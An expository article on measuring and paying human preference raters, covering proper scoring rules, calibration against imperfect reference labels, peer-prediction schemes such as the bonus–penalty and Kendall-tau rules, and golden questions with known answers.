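The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a rater gives a statement and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A rater who is 90% sure that A is better scores 0.01 if A is better and 0.81 if B is. Forecasting studies often add the squared errors for both outcomes, as *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) does, which doubles these figures to 0.02 and 1.62.

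The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to the true answer. A rater who gives one answer a probability of 90% scores 0.11 if that answer is true and 2.30 if it is not. Developers use the same formula as the loss when they train reward models.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that people expect their best score when they state what they believe. Suppose a rater believes that A is better with probability q but reports r. The expected Brier score is

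q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The rater cannot change q(1 − q), and (r − q)² is smallest when r equals q. The expected logarithmic score is

−q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

The slope of the expected penalty with respect to r is (r − q)/(r(1 − r)), which is negative when r < q and positive when r > q. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at r = q here too.

The logarithmic score penalises extreme confidence in a wrong answer more heavily than the Brier score does. When a rater is wrong, raising their stated confidence from 90% to 99% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic score from 2.3 to 4.6. A wrong answer at 100% has an infinite logarithmic score, so in practice people cap the probabilities. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trains AI judges to state probabilities, caps them at 0.1% and 99.9%.

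Proper scores give only a weak incentive for small corrections. A rater who believes 70% and says 80% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.01. Proper scores also encourage honest reports only if raters want the best average score. A rater who cares only about finishing first on a leaderboard may do better by exaggerating, because winning requires an unusually good score.

### Payment for correct choices

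Suppose a project pays a rater $1 for each choice that matches the reference label. A rater who thinks A is better with probability q expects to earn q dollars by choosing A and 1 − q dollars by choosing B. A is the better choice whenever q is above 0.5, so a rater who is 51% sure gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. Asking for a confidence rating as well doesn't help if the payment ignores it.

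Paying in proportion to stated confidence is worse, because raters earn the most by claiming to be certain even when they are not. Suppose a rater who reports confidence r earns r dollars if right and 1 − r dollars if wrong. A rater who is 70% confident earns 58 cents on average by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 70 cents by reporting 100%.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) used a bonus scheme with a similar problem. Full confidence earned 0.60 for a right answer and lost 0.60 for a wrong one. The next step down on the slider earned 0.45 or lost 0.30, and abstaining earned 0.15. To maximize the expected bonus from these three options, a person should abstain below 60% confidence, choose the intermediate step from 60% to about 67%, and claim full confidence above that. The choice shows roughly which range a person's belief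 falls in, but someone who is only 70% sure can report full confidence.

The more likely answer also depends on more than what the rater sees in the text. If the rater can recognise that one response comes from a newer chatbot that usually wins, choosing that response may pay better even when it looks slightly worse. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes a payment that removes this incentive by dividing the reward for a correct answer by how common that answer is.

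### Splitting the Brier score

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split an average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are calculated from answers grouped by stated confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of right answers. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better, unlike in most uses of the word. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share.

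Suppose Mara makes 100 choices. She is 90% sure of 50 of them and gets 35 right, and she is 60% sure of the other 50 and gets 30 right. Her accuracy is 70% on the choices she was 90% sure of, 60% on the others and 65% overall.

- Reliability: half of (0.90 − 0.70)² plus half of (0.60 − 0.60)², or 0.020
- Resolution: half of (0.70 − 0.65)² plus half of (0.60 − 0.65)², or 0.0025
- Uncertainty: 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275

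Her Brier score is 0.020 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. She would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, and 0.2275 by saying 65% every time, which is better than she did with two levels of confidence.

Her 90% answers are clearly overconfident, since the margin of error on 35 out of 50 is about 13 percentage points. The evidence that she knows which of her choices are better is very weak, because chance alone would produce an average resolution of about 0.0023 if her accuracy were 65% at both levels of confidence.

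Mara predicts whether her own choice is right, so her uncertainty term depends on her accuracy, whereas a weather forecaster's depends on the weather. This complicates comparisons between raters. To avoid the problem, we can restate each answer as the probability that the left response is better, so that 90% for the right response becomes 10% for the left. With the sides assigned at random, uncertainty is 0.25 for every rater. If Mara's accuracy doesn't depend on the side, her score is still 0.245 (0.020 − 0.025 + 0.25), but her accuracy now counts as resolution.

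### What counts as a right answer

Calibration and proper scoring both require a reference label, which can be an expert's answer, a panel's majority choice, the rater's own later choice or an outcome that can be checked.

An expert's answer is a good reference when the expert knows something that settles the matter, such as whether a proof is valid. On questions of taste or judgement, calibration against an expert measures how well the rater predicts that expert. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed. In such a project, a rater who was 90% sure could look overconfident simply because the researchers' own choices were noisy.

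A panel's majority vote has less random noise than a single rater's judgement, but it keeps any bias the raters share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. In the OpenAI project, taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had an independent 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers on every pair, the majority would have reached 81%. The shortfall could come from shared errors, differences in difficulty between pairs or inconsistency among the researchers.

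The majority also depends on who is on the panel. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A panel should not include the rater it is checking. If everyone chooses at random on a pair, a member of a three-person panel will still match its majority 75% of the time.

The instructions need to specify whether raters are predicting the majority's choice or that of one randomly chosen person, because the probabilities can differ. If 60% of a large population prefers A, a rater who knows this should be nearly certain that the majority will choose A but only 60% sure that a randomly chosen person will. For predictions about a random person, Li and colleagues prove that the Brier score is best on average when the stated probability equals the share of the population that prefers that option,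 even if each pair has only one label. Their experiments replaced real raters with a Gemini model simulating randomly chosen people.

Scoring a rater's confidence against their own later choice measures how well they predict themselves. This suits matters of taste but cannot reveal a consistent mistake. A rater who always picks the longer answer, even when it is worse, can be 100% sure of repeating every choice and be perfectly calibrated.

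Even a rater with accurate self-knowledge can look overconfident by this measure. Suppose she picks A 80% of the time and knows it. If she reports 80% whichever response she picks, she will repeat only 68% of her choices (0.8² + 0.2²). To be calibrated, she would have to report 80% after picking A and 20% after picking B, which means admitting that she would probably reverse her choice of B.

A checkable consequence, such as whether a program runs, is the closest equivalent to rain in a weather forecast. But a test usually covers only part of what makes a response better. A rater who prefers clear, well-documented code will lose points whenever the messier program passes one more test. If both programs pass or both fail, the test doesn't show which is better, so calibration can be measured only on pairs where the results differ.

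### When the reference label is wrong

A faulty reference makes a calibrated rater look overconfident. Suppose the rater is right 90% of the time, and the reference independently errs on 20% of the pairs. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. In general, if the rater's true accuracy is q and the reference's error rate is e,

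observed agreement = e + (1 − 2e)q

With e = 0.2, a true 100% looks like 80%, a true 70% looks like 62%, and 50% stays at 50%. A rater who appears well calibrated against such a reference may be too cautious.

Reversing the formula gives the rater's true accuracy. If the reference in Mara's example errs on 10% of pairs, her observed 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80, or 75%. She is still overconfident at 90%, but less than her observed accuracy suggested.

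The same effect complicates the results of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Raters who had not read a story chose between two answers to a question about it, after reading a debate between two people who had. When the raters were at least 95% sure, they chose the official answer 88% of the time. The researchers estimate that about 92.5% of the official answers are correct. If the errors are independent, a rater who is right about the story 95% of the time would match the official answer on 88% of questions, so the faulty answers could explain most of the apparent overconfidence about the stories. However, the researchers asked raters to predict the official answer, so a well-calibrated rater would have allowed for mistakes in it.

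A rater and a reference agree more often when they make the same errors. If the rater is right on 90% of pairs and the reference on 80%, they agree on 74% of pairs when their errors are independent, but on 90% when the reference is also wrong on every pair the rater gets wrong. A panel that shares the rater's bias toward long answers will therefore make the rater look better than an independent panel of the same accuracy would.

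Liu and Chen correct the score itself, in a method called surrogate scoring. If the reference errs equally often in both directions, the corrected penalty is

[(1 − e) × penalty if the reference is right − e × penalty if it is wrong] / (1 − 2e)

If a rater reports 90% confidence and the reference label has an error rate of e = 0.2, the corrected Brier score is (0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81)/0.6, or −0.257, when the reference agrees with the rater, and (0.8 × 0.81 − 0.2 × 0.01)/0.6, or 1.077, when it disagrees. Both values fall outside the ordinary Brier range of 0 to 1, but they average to the ordinary score against the true label. That average is 0.01 if the rater is right, since the reference then agrees 80% of the time, and 0.81 if the rater is wrong.

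The correction makes the score noisier. For a calibrated rater who always says 90%, the corrected score needs about six times as many labels as a score against the truth to reach the same precision. As e approaches 50%, the required number grows without limit.

The correction assumes that a true answer exists, that the error rates are known, and that the reference's errors are independent of the rater's. The general formula allows different error rates in the two directions, as long as they add up to less than 100%. Liu and Chen can also estimate the error rates from raters' reports alone, but only if one answer is more common than the other. This doesn't work when left and right positions are random, because both answers are then equally common.

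The correction also assumes that the reference errs equally often on every pair, which is doubtful for preferences because experts probably make more mistakes on close pairs. Suppose the reference errs on 10% of the pairs where a calibrated rater says 90%, and on 30% of those where the rater says 60%. The rater then agrees with the reference on 82% of the first group and 54% of the second. Correcting both figures with the average error rate of 20% gives an impossible accuracy of 103% for the first group and 57% for the second.

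The error rate is also hard to estimate. The OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, which is the rate expected if each erred independently on 16% of them. With that error rate, raters who match a researcher 77% of the time would be right about 90% of the time, making them more accurate than the researchers who were checking them. The margins of error are wide enough that the two groups may be equally accurate. It is also possible that in many pairs neither summary was better, so there was no right answer.

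*Replication Markets* (2020) applied surrogate scoring to predictions about whether scientific findings would replicate, but cautions that the method is not guaranteed to identify the best experts without the true answers. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes an alternative, proxy scoring, which scores each forecast against the group's average after moving that average further from 50%. This gives the right incentives if the adjusted average is an unbiased estimate of the truth, which is hard to verify for a question of taste.

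### What a confidence rating means

When a rater reports 80% confidence in a judgement, we can check that number only after specifying the event it predicts. The rater might mean an 80% chance that an expert would agree, that most people would agree, or that the rater would choose the same response tomorrow. If the form just asks "How confident are you?", raters may interpret the question differently.

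Most projects collect phrases such as "slightly better" instead of probabilities. These phrases describe the size of a difference, not the rater's certainty. If two responses are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, a rater can be certain that the other is slightly better. Size and certainty also differed in *Emotion Ratings* (2021), where people rated the intensity of emotion in a text and their confidence that it was there. They were sometimes very confident about a weak emotion, but they never combined the highest intensity with the lowest confidence.

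A project can still estimate what each phrase predicts for a particular rater. The OpenAI researchers had raters express confidence on a nine-point scale, then found a threshold for each rater above which their labels should agree with the researchers' 80% of the time. This avoids assuming that "slightly better" means 60% for everyone, but the estimates require a lot of data. The average rater contributed 75 labels to HelpSteer2. If those were spread over four phrases, the accuracy for each phrase would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The estimates may also be wrong for a new batch, because the same phrase may predict less agreement when the pairs are closer in quality.

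A rater's stated confidence can be useful even if the numbers are wrong, as long as it is higher for right choices than for wrong ones. A rater who says 99% when right and 98% when wrong is badly calibrated, but the project could use her confidence to separate her good labels from her bad ones perfectly. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence will be useful in this way. If a rater always says 65% and is right 65% of the time, she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help the project find her mistakes.

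One way to measure how well a rater's confidence separates her right choices from her wrong ones is to draw one of each at random and check which had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Mara's right choice has the higher confidence 55.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. A project can correct her poor calibration afterwards by relabelling her 90% as 70%, but it cannot fix her inability to tell her right choices from her wrong ones.

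### Studies of raters' confidence

Little research seems to have been published on the calibration of people who supply ordinary preference labels. The study by Michael and colleagues comes close, because its raters chose between two answers and gave probabilities, though the questions were factual. A rater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the official answer, minus 0.05 for each further round of argument they requested. The researchers paid raters by the hour regardless of score, but ranked them on a leaderboard.

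The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points for debates between humans and 16 or 17 points in the other three conditions. Even a perfectly calibrated group would show a gap of up to about 6 points in a sample of 154 debates, so some of the measured gap is chance. In every condition, the raters were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure. Below that level, they were underconfident in human debates and overconfident when a single human adviser argued for one answer.

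Wrong answers given with high confidence greatly lowered these raters' scores. In sessions with a single human adviser, they chose the official answer 74% of the time. If they had always reported 74% confidence, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. They actually averaged slightly below −1, the score for always reporting 50%. In human debates, they were right 84% of the time and averaged roughly −0.8, compared with −0.63 for always reporting 84%.

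Calibration may depend on the task as well as the person. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had 21 raters judge both debates and sessions with a single adviser. Brier scores varied more among raters in the single-adviser sessions, mainly because some raters did much better than others when the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people chose which of two image generators had produced the more negative pictures and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their confidence averaged 4.18 when they agreed with the majority and 3.86 when they disagreed. It was also slightly higher when the choice was unanimous, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some people were very confident while disagreeing with everyone else, as one would expect if they had firm but different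 standards.

*FARPLS* (2024) tested a tool that helps people compare the movements of robots. People without the tool were significantly less consistent, but their average confidence was not significantly lower (4.81, against 5.29 with the tool). The paper suggests that they may have been overconfident. The evidence for this is thin, because a larger study might have found the difference in confidence to be significant.

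The wording of a response can also affect people's confidence in it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of a model's answers and how uncertain they sounded, and asked people how confident they were in them. The average correlation between two people's ratings across these variations was about 0.55 in two experiments and 0.34 in a third. These correlations use each person's average ratings, so agreement about individual answers was probably lower.

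### Calibration in forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that people can learn to give better probabilities comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to training and to teams, and collected their forecasts on 199 questions over two years. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

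In the first year, halfway through the time a question was open, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.40 on the doubled scale, where always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50. Trained people working alone scored 0.36, and trained people in teams scored 0.30. In the second year, the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own. These teams scored 0.19, compared with 0.39 for untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues report that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters all improved both calibration and resolution.

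*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. Mellers and colleagues' forecasters received the same payment however well they did, so money for accuracy was not the reason for their gains. Leaderboards showed the best scores.

It is unclear how much of this applies to raters, because the forecasters eventually learned what had happened, while a rater comparing two poems never gets a correct answer to check against. A project could train and score raters on pairs with checkable answers, but nobody seems to have tested whether better calibration on facts carries over to matters of taste.

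In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) asked why the forecasters improved. Their model divides a group's errors into bias, a lack of information, and noise. For example, people might estimate the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads, which is 25%. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Someone who sees the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and that variation reflects information because it is correlated with the outcome. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise.

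In this model, noise is any variation in judgements that is unrelated to the truth, even if the rater repeats the same judgements in a retest. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer has a retest rate of 100%, but if length is unrelated to quality, all the variation in her judgements is noise. Repeating pairs can therefore detect only some of the noise. To measure the rest, a project needs outcomes for many pairs.

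Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction contributed most to all three of the project's methods, even training designed to remove biases. The blog Commoncog quotes Satopää's earlier account of the results, in which only teamwork reduced bias, while teamwork and grouping the best forecasters both increased information. In slides on the model, INSEAD (2023) recommends noise audits, training and combining several judgements. A project can combine judgements without knowing the right answers, but then it cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from less noise and how much from better information.

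### Checks that need no outcome

We can detect some errors in a rater's probabilities without knowing which response is better. Suppose a rater gives A a 70% chance of being better, and later, with the sides swapped, gives B a 50% chance. If ties are impossible, these should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Changing them to 60% and 40% would improve the combined Brier score by 0.02 whichever response is better, from 0.34 to 0.32 if it is A and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is B.

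If three responses have a true ranking, the stated probabilities must also satisfy the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to choice probabilities. These checks apply to raters as well as forecasters, but passing them proves little, because a rater who always says 50% is perfectly coherent yet gives the project no information.

Another approach scores people on how well they predict other people's judgements. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose it for questions that will take decades to resolve or will never be resolved. They would randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each to predict the other's median judgement. Each team gets its score within days. If the teams cannot coordinate and each expects the other to be looking for the truth, their best strategy is to work out the right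 answer. Their paper cites a 2021 experiment in which such predictions were often as accurate as direct forecasts.

For raters, this could mean predicting the choices of a separate panel of experts. The forecasting result is encouraging, but it depended on selecting forecasters for their record on questions with known outcomes, and nobody has such a record on poems. Karger and colleagues warn that two teams may converge because they share a misconception. A rater who knows that the panel likes long answers would score well by predicting that it will choose them, whatever she thinks of them.

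They recommend trusting such scores only if they reduce noise or bias, or predict objective results. They would also pair each question that can eventually be resolved with a prediction of the other team's answer. A labelling project could similarly mix in factual pairs with known answers. If the raters who best predict the panel are no more accurate on those pairs than other raters, there is little reason to trust their scores on the rest.

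## Scoring raters against one another when there is no true answer

A project without reference labels can still pay raters according to how their choices relate to other raters' choices. Such payment rules, called peer prediction, are meant to make honest answers pay better than guesses or lies, even though nobody can check any single answer.

### Why paying for agreement goes wrong

The simplest rule pays a rater $1 whenever her choice matches another rater's choice on the same pair. Suppose Iris thinks the shorter of two responses is better but expects 70% of raters to pick the longer one. She can expect to earn 30 cents by answering honestly and 70 cents by picking the longer response, so the rule rewards her for guessing the popular answer rather than giving her own.

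Raters can also earn more as a group if none of them reads the responses. At the InstructGPT raters' agreement rate, raters who answered honestly would earn about 73 cents per label under this rule. If they all picked the longer response, they would match every time and earn the full dollar.

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each rater gives her own choice and also predicts what share of the others will make each choice. Her choice then earns

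ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If raters predict on average that 25% will pick the shorter response and 40% actually do, that choice earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If they predict 75% for the longer response and 60% pick it, that choice earns −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This method rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who prefers the shorter response will usually expect it to be more popular than the average rater predicts. But Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) object in *Carrot and Stick* that the method requires complicated reports. It also needs many raters for each pair.

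A later approach, from Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013, needs only the raters' answers, but it needs them on many interchangeable tasks. Suppose two people label photos as "cat" or "no cat". Each earns $1 for matching the other on a photo they both saw, and loses $1 if that answer matches the other person's answer on a different photo. If both always say "cat", each earns $1 − $1 = $0. If half of the photos show cats and both people label them correctly, each earns an average of $1 − $0.50 = $0.50. The penalty corrects for chance agreement, much as kappa does.

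The correction works because the answer for one photo reveals nothing about the answer for the other, but comparisons that share a response are related. If Iris prefers A to B, then A is probably a good response, and a colleague will probably prefer A to C as well. When raters make no errors and all orders of the three responses are equally likely, the colleague picks A two thirds of the time. Using that comparison for the deduction cuts Iris's average pay for honesty from 50 cents to 33. The incentive therefore depends on which comparison the project uses for the deduction, and proofs that assume independent tasks no longer apply.

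### The bonus–penalty rule

Chen, Feng and Yu turn this dependence between comparisons into the source of the incentive. Their rule needs three responses and three raters, each of whom judges a single pair:

- Iris compares A with B.
- Jack compares C with B.
- Kate compares C with A.

Record each choice as +1 if the rater picks the first response named and −1 if she or he picks the second. Iris's payment is

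payment = Iris × Jack − Iris × Kate

The rater gains by matching Jack and loses by matching Kate. If she prefers A to B, then B is probably weak, so Jack is more likely to pick C over B. A is also probably strong, so Kate is less likely to pick C over A.

Suppose that raters make no errors, that all six orders of the responses are equally likely, and that Iris sees that A is better than B. Three orders remain possible:

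| True order, best first | Jack picks | Kate picks | Iris earns for A | Iris earns for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | C | A | 2 | −2 |
| A, B, C | B | A | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | C | C | 0 | 0 |

She earns 2/3 on average if she tells the truth and loses 2/3 on average if she lies. She earns 0 on average if she tosses a coin. She also earns 0 if all three raters always pick the first response named, because her match with Jack and her match with Kate cancel out. The same three labels can determine Jack's and Kate's payments too.

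### The link to a transitivity test

Let x, y and z be the results for A against B, B against C, and C against A, again written as +1 or −1. The three choices form a loop when all three results are equal, so

T = 3/4 − (xy + xz + yz)/4

is 0 for a loop and 1 for any set of choices that fits a ranking. Iris's answer is x and Kate's is z. Jack's comparison names the responses in the opposite order, so his answer is −y. Substituting these gives

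T = payment/4 + 3/4 + (Jack × Kate)/4

Iris cannot affect the last two terms, so she maximises her expected payment by giving the answer most likely to make the three choices fit a single ranking.

This tests the pooled choices, though, not whether Iris's own preferences are transitive, because she judged only one of the three pairs.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen, Feng and Yu prove that, under their assumptions, a rater who expects the others to be honest earns most by being honest herself. Among the stable arrangements in which all raters follow the same strategy, none pays more than honesty, and the only one that pays as much is for everyone to report the opposite of what they think. No payment rule can prevent that tie without further information, but a few pairs with known answers would expose the reversal.

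The proof assumes that raters want to maximise their average payment and ignores the effort of reading. Before anyone has read the responses, each must be equally likely to be the better one. Raters must share the same choice probabilities, with independent noise. Those probabilities must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that, given three ranked responses, raters choose the best over the worst more reliably than they choose the better response in either neighbouring pair.

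Without that last condition, the scoring can reward lying. In one of the paper's examples, raters pick the better of two neighbouring responses 90% of the time but prefer the best to the worst only 60% of the time. This could happen if they judged close pairs by tone and distant ones by accuracy. The choice probabilities are still weakly transitive, but an honest rater loses 0.21 per comparison on average and a liar gains 0.21.

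The underlying requirement is that Jack is more likely than Kate to match Iris, whichever response Iris prefers. Chen, Feng and Yu call this uniform dominance. They prove that any payment that rewards honesty whenever uniform dominance holds must be a rescaled version of theirs, plus an amount that does not depend on the rater's own report. A project could therefore add 2 to every payment, so that nobody ever owed money, without changing the incentive.

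Ordinary mistakes weaken the incentive to be honest. If every rater follows the true order but makes mistakes on 15% of comparisons, two raters agree about 75% of the time, close to the InstructGPT figure. The average payment for honesty then falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Individual payments also vary so much that over 75 labels (the average per rater in HelpSteer2), a rater who tosses coins would have about a 6% chance of earning more than an honest one.

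### Sushi and Last.fm

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on an existing dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, calculated the payment, and averaged it over 100 such draws. Their main analysis covered 249 women of similar age and background, selected to fit the assumptions better. With the real rankings, 76.3% of these women had a positive average payment, compared with about half when everyone answered at random.

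Selecting a similar group made little difference. Across all 5,000 people in the dataset, the average payment was 0.138, and 78.5% had a positive average. Only about 77% of the triples in the full dataset satisfied strong transitivity, so the rule seems to work despite some violations.

The average of 0.138 is about a fifth of the noiseless value, presumably because tastes in sushi differ. With an average this low, about one person in five earned nothing or lost money with their real ranking. Most of them were probably unlucky, since 100 draws with that average would leave roughly 17% of people at or below zero by chance. The rest may have had unusual tastes.

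The second dataset, from the music site Last.fm, recorded which artists 1,892 users listened to most and who was friends with whom, but contained no comparisons. The rule rewarded users for matching a friend and penalized them for matching someone who was not a friend. On whether a user listened to Lady Gaga, the average payment was 0.37 for real answers and near zero for random ones. For the Beatles, the average for real answers was only 0.137. These results support the general idea that a project needs one peer who is more likely than another to agree with the rater, but they are weak evidence about preference labels.

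Nobody in either dataset received these payments, so the results show that real answers would have earned more than random ones, but not that the payments would have led people to answer more honestly or carefully.

### The Kendall-tau rule

Some projects have raters rank several responses at once, as the InstructGPT raters did. For such data, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to paying for agreement. A rater gains 1 point for each pair of responses that she and a peer put in the same order, and loses 1 point for each pair they order differently. With M responses,

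score against one peer = M(M − 1)/2 − 2 × (number of pairs in a different order)

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. Four responses make six pairs, so a rater who orders one pair differently from her peer scores 6 − 2 = 4. If several people rank the same responses, her total is the sum of her scores against each of them.

Paying raters for agreement is safe here only because the assumptions rule out a popular answer that raters could guess without reading. Before anyone reads the responses, every order must be equally likely, and raters must treat all responses alike. For any two responses, a rater must also be more likely to form impressions that match the true order than to form the same impressions with the two responses swapped. Under these assumptions, if Iris judges A to be better than B, her peer is more likely to agree than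 to disagree. Raters may differ in how noisy they are, which the bonus–penalty theorem does not allow, but they must all judge the same underlying quality.

Paying raters for agreement also gives them a reason to coordinate on a fixed ranking, which would earn everyone the maximum. The paper's remedy is to shuffle the responses separately for each rater, and perhaps rephrase them, so that "first, second, third" refers to a different order for each person. Once raters cannot coordinate on labels or positions, honest rankings earn the most on average, although raters would again earn the same if they all reversed their rankings.

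### Why the average payment is not enough

A rater may care about more than her average score, for instance if the project rehires only people above a cutoff. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, called stochastic dominance. If the other raters are honest, an honest report gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other report. She should then be honest whether she dislikes risk, enjoys it or only wants to clear the cutoff.

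The proof starts from a false ranking and repeatedly swaps two neighbouring responses that the rater believes are in the wrong order. Each swap affects her score only through that pair. Her peers are at least as likely to agree with her judgement of the pair by any given margin as to disagree with it by the same margin. Each swap therefore shifts the distribution of her score upwards or leaves it unchanged, and the swaps end at her honest ranking.

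A scoring rule can give honest raters the highest average score and still leave them a reason to lie, as a variation on one of the paper's examples shows. Iris's honest ranking is A, B, C, and the project scores her by adding up her agreement with three people who each judged one pair. Alice compared A with B and Charlie compared A with C, both accurately, while Bob tossed a coin to choose between B and C. Suppose that a possible true order becomes half as likely with each pair on which it differs from Iris's ranking. If she reports B, A, C instead, her average score falls by 0.67, but her chance of the worst possible score, −3, also falls, from 7.1% to 4.8%. If she would lose her job for scoring −3, she might do better to lie. When raters see different subsets of responses, the paper's method therefore scores each rater against one randomly chosen peer instead of adding up agreement with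 several.

In simulations that met the assumptions, with 25 raters and 30 items, honest rankings earned a better distribution of payments than random ones, as the theorem predicts. In the sushi data, the real rankings did better than random ones over most, but not all, of the range of scores.

The paper also tests how well payments track the quality of a rater's report. It measures how far the average payment falls as a rater becomes noisier, relative to the spread of payments. The Kendall-tau rule was the most sensitive of the rules tested as the number of items grew, ahead of the bonus–penalty rule. In the sushi data, payments fell steadily as the researchers made more random swaps in one person's ranking.

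The comparison somewhat favours the Kendall-tau rule, because that rule used every pair in everyone's rankings, whereas the bonus–penalty rule treated a sample of pairs as separate tasks. A labelling project would also have far less data per prompt than 25 rankings of 30 items. The Kendall-tau rule needs at least two people to judge the same pair. The bonus–penalty rule can work with one rater per pair, but only if the project collects all three comparisons among three responses.

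### Planted questions with known answers

The usual alternative is to mix in pairs with known answers, often called golden questions, and pay raters a bonus for getting them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these pairs should have clear answers and look like ordinary work.

Pairs with clear answers matter because attentive raters and those who sometimes guess score almost the same on close pairs. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, an attentive rater gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of all pairs gives it 58% of the time. On pairs where everyone who reads the responses agrees, the figures are 100% and 90%, so the rater who guesses makes five mistakes on average over 50 such pairs.

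This is also why checking a rater against an expert takes so many ordinary labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that, even under optimistic assumptions, it would take 100 to 500 labels per rater in three of four preference datasets. Far fewer were enough in the fourth, where most preferences were clear. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check could require experts to label so many items that it would be just as practical to have them do all the labelling.

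Liu and colleagues find clear pairs cheaply by using an existing reward model and keeping the pairs on which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They suggest that experts check the selection, which seems important because a reward model that has learned to favour long responses may be most certain about pairs with a large difference in length. Paying raters to match the model would then reinforce that bias.

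They tested the method with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits study participants. Some saw golden questions chosen this way, and others saw pairs with an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check. People who passed and people who failed differed more in their accuracy on the remaining pairs when the golden questions looked like ordinary work. Such questions are therefore better for identifying accurate raters, but the result does not establish that the bonus made anyone work harder. Some people may also have failed because of low skill or unusual tastes rather than carelessness.

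A bonus with a single cutoff also changes how people work. Adding questions to a test of raters' care makes it more precise, so raters can safely ease off until they are just above the cutoff. Liu and colleagues prove that uncertainty about who gets the bonus therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions, instead of exponentially as in ordinary testing. Going from 25 questions to 100 would reduce it to about 42% of its former size.

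*How Humans Help LLMs* compares such a bonus with pay that rises steadily with the measured quality of the work. Under steadily rising pay, the project's loss from not observing quality directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks would cut it to a quarter. The comparison assumes that raters can choose any level of effort. If they could choose only between a few levels, such as working or not, the cutoff bonus would do better.

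No published experiment seems to have compared the labels preference raters give when paid by peer prediction and when paid by golden questions. Golden questions have the advantage that raters cannot profit by all adopting the same shortcut, unless the known answers follow it too. But they mostly test easy pairs, and a rater may get those right while doing badly on close ones. Peer prediction gives some incentive on every pair that has suitable peers, although the incentive is weakest where raters disagree most. A project could use both, paying for most of the work by peer prediction and planting pairs with known answers to check that the raters have not settled on a shortcut.

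### Shared shortcuts and minority tastes

Peer prediction can reward a bias that all raters share. Under the bonus–penalty rule, honest raters who make errors 15% of the time earn 0.33 per comparison. If they all switch to picking the longer response, their choices fit a single ranking perfectly and they earn 0.67. A rater who keeps judging quality then earns nothing on average if quality is unrelated to length. Shuffling the responses does not help, because each response keeps its length.

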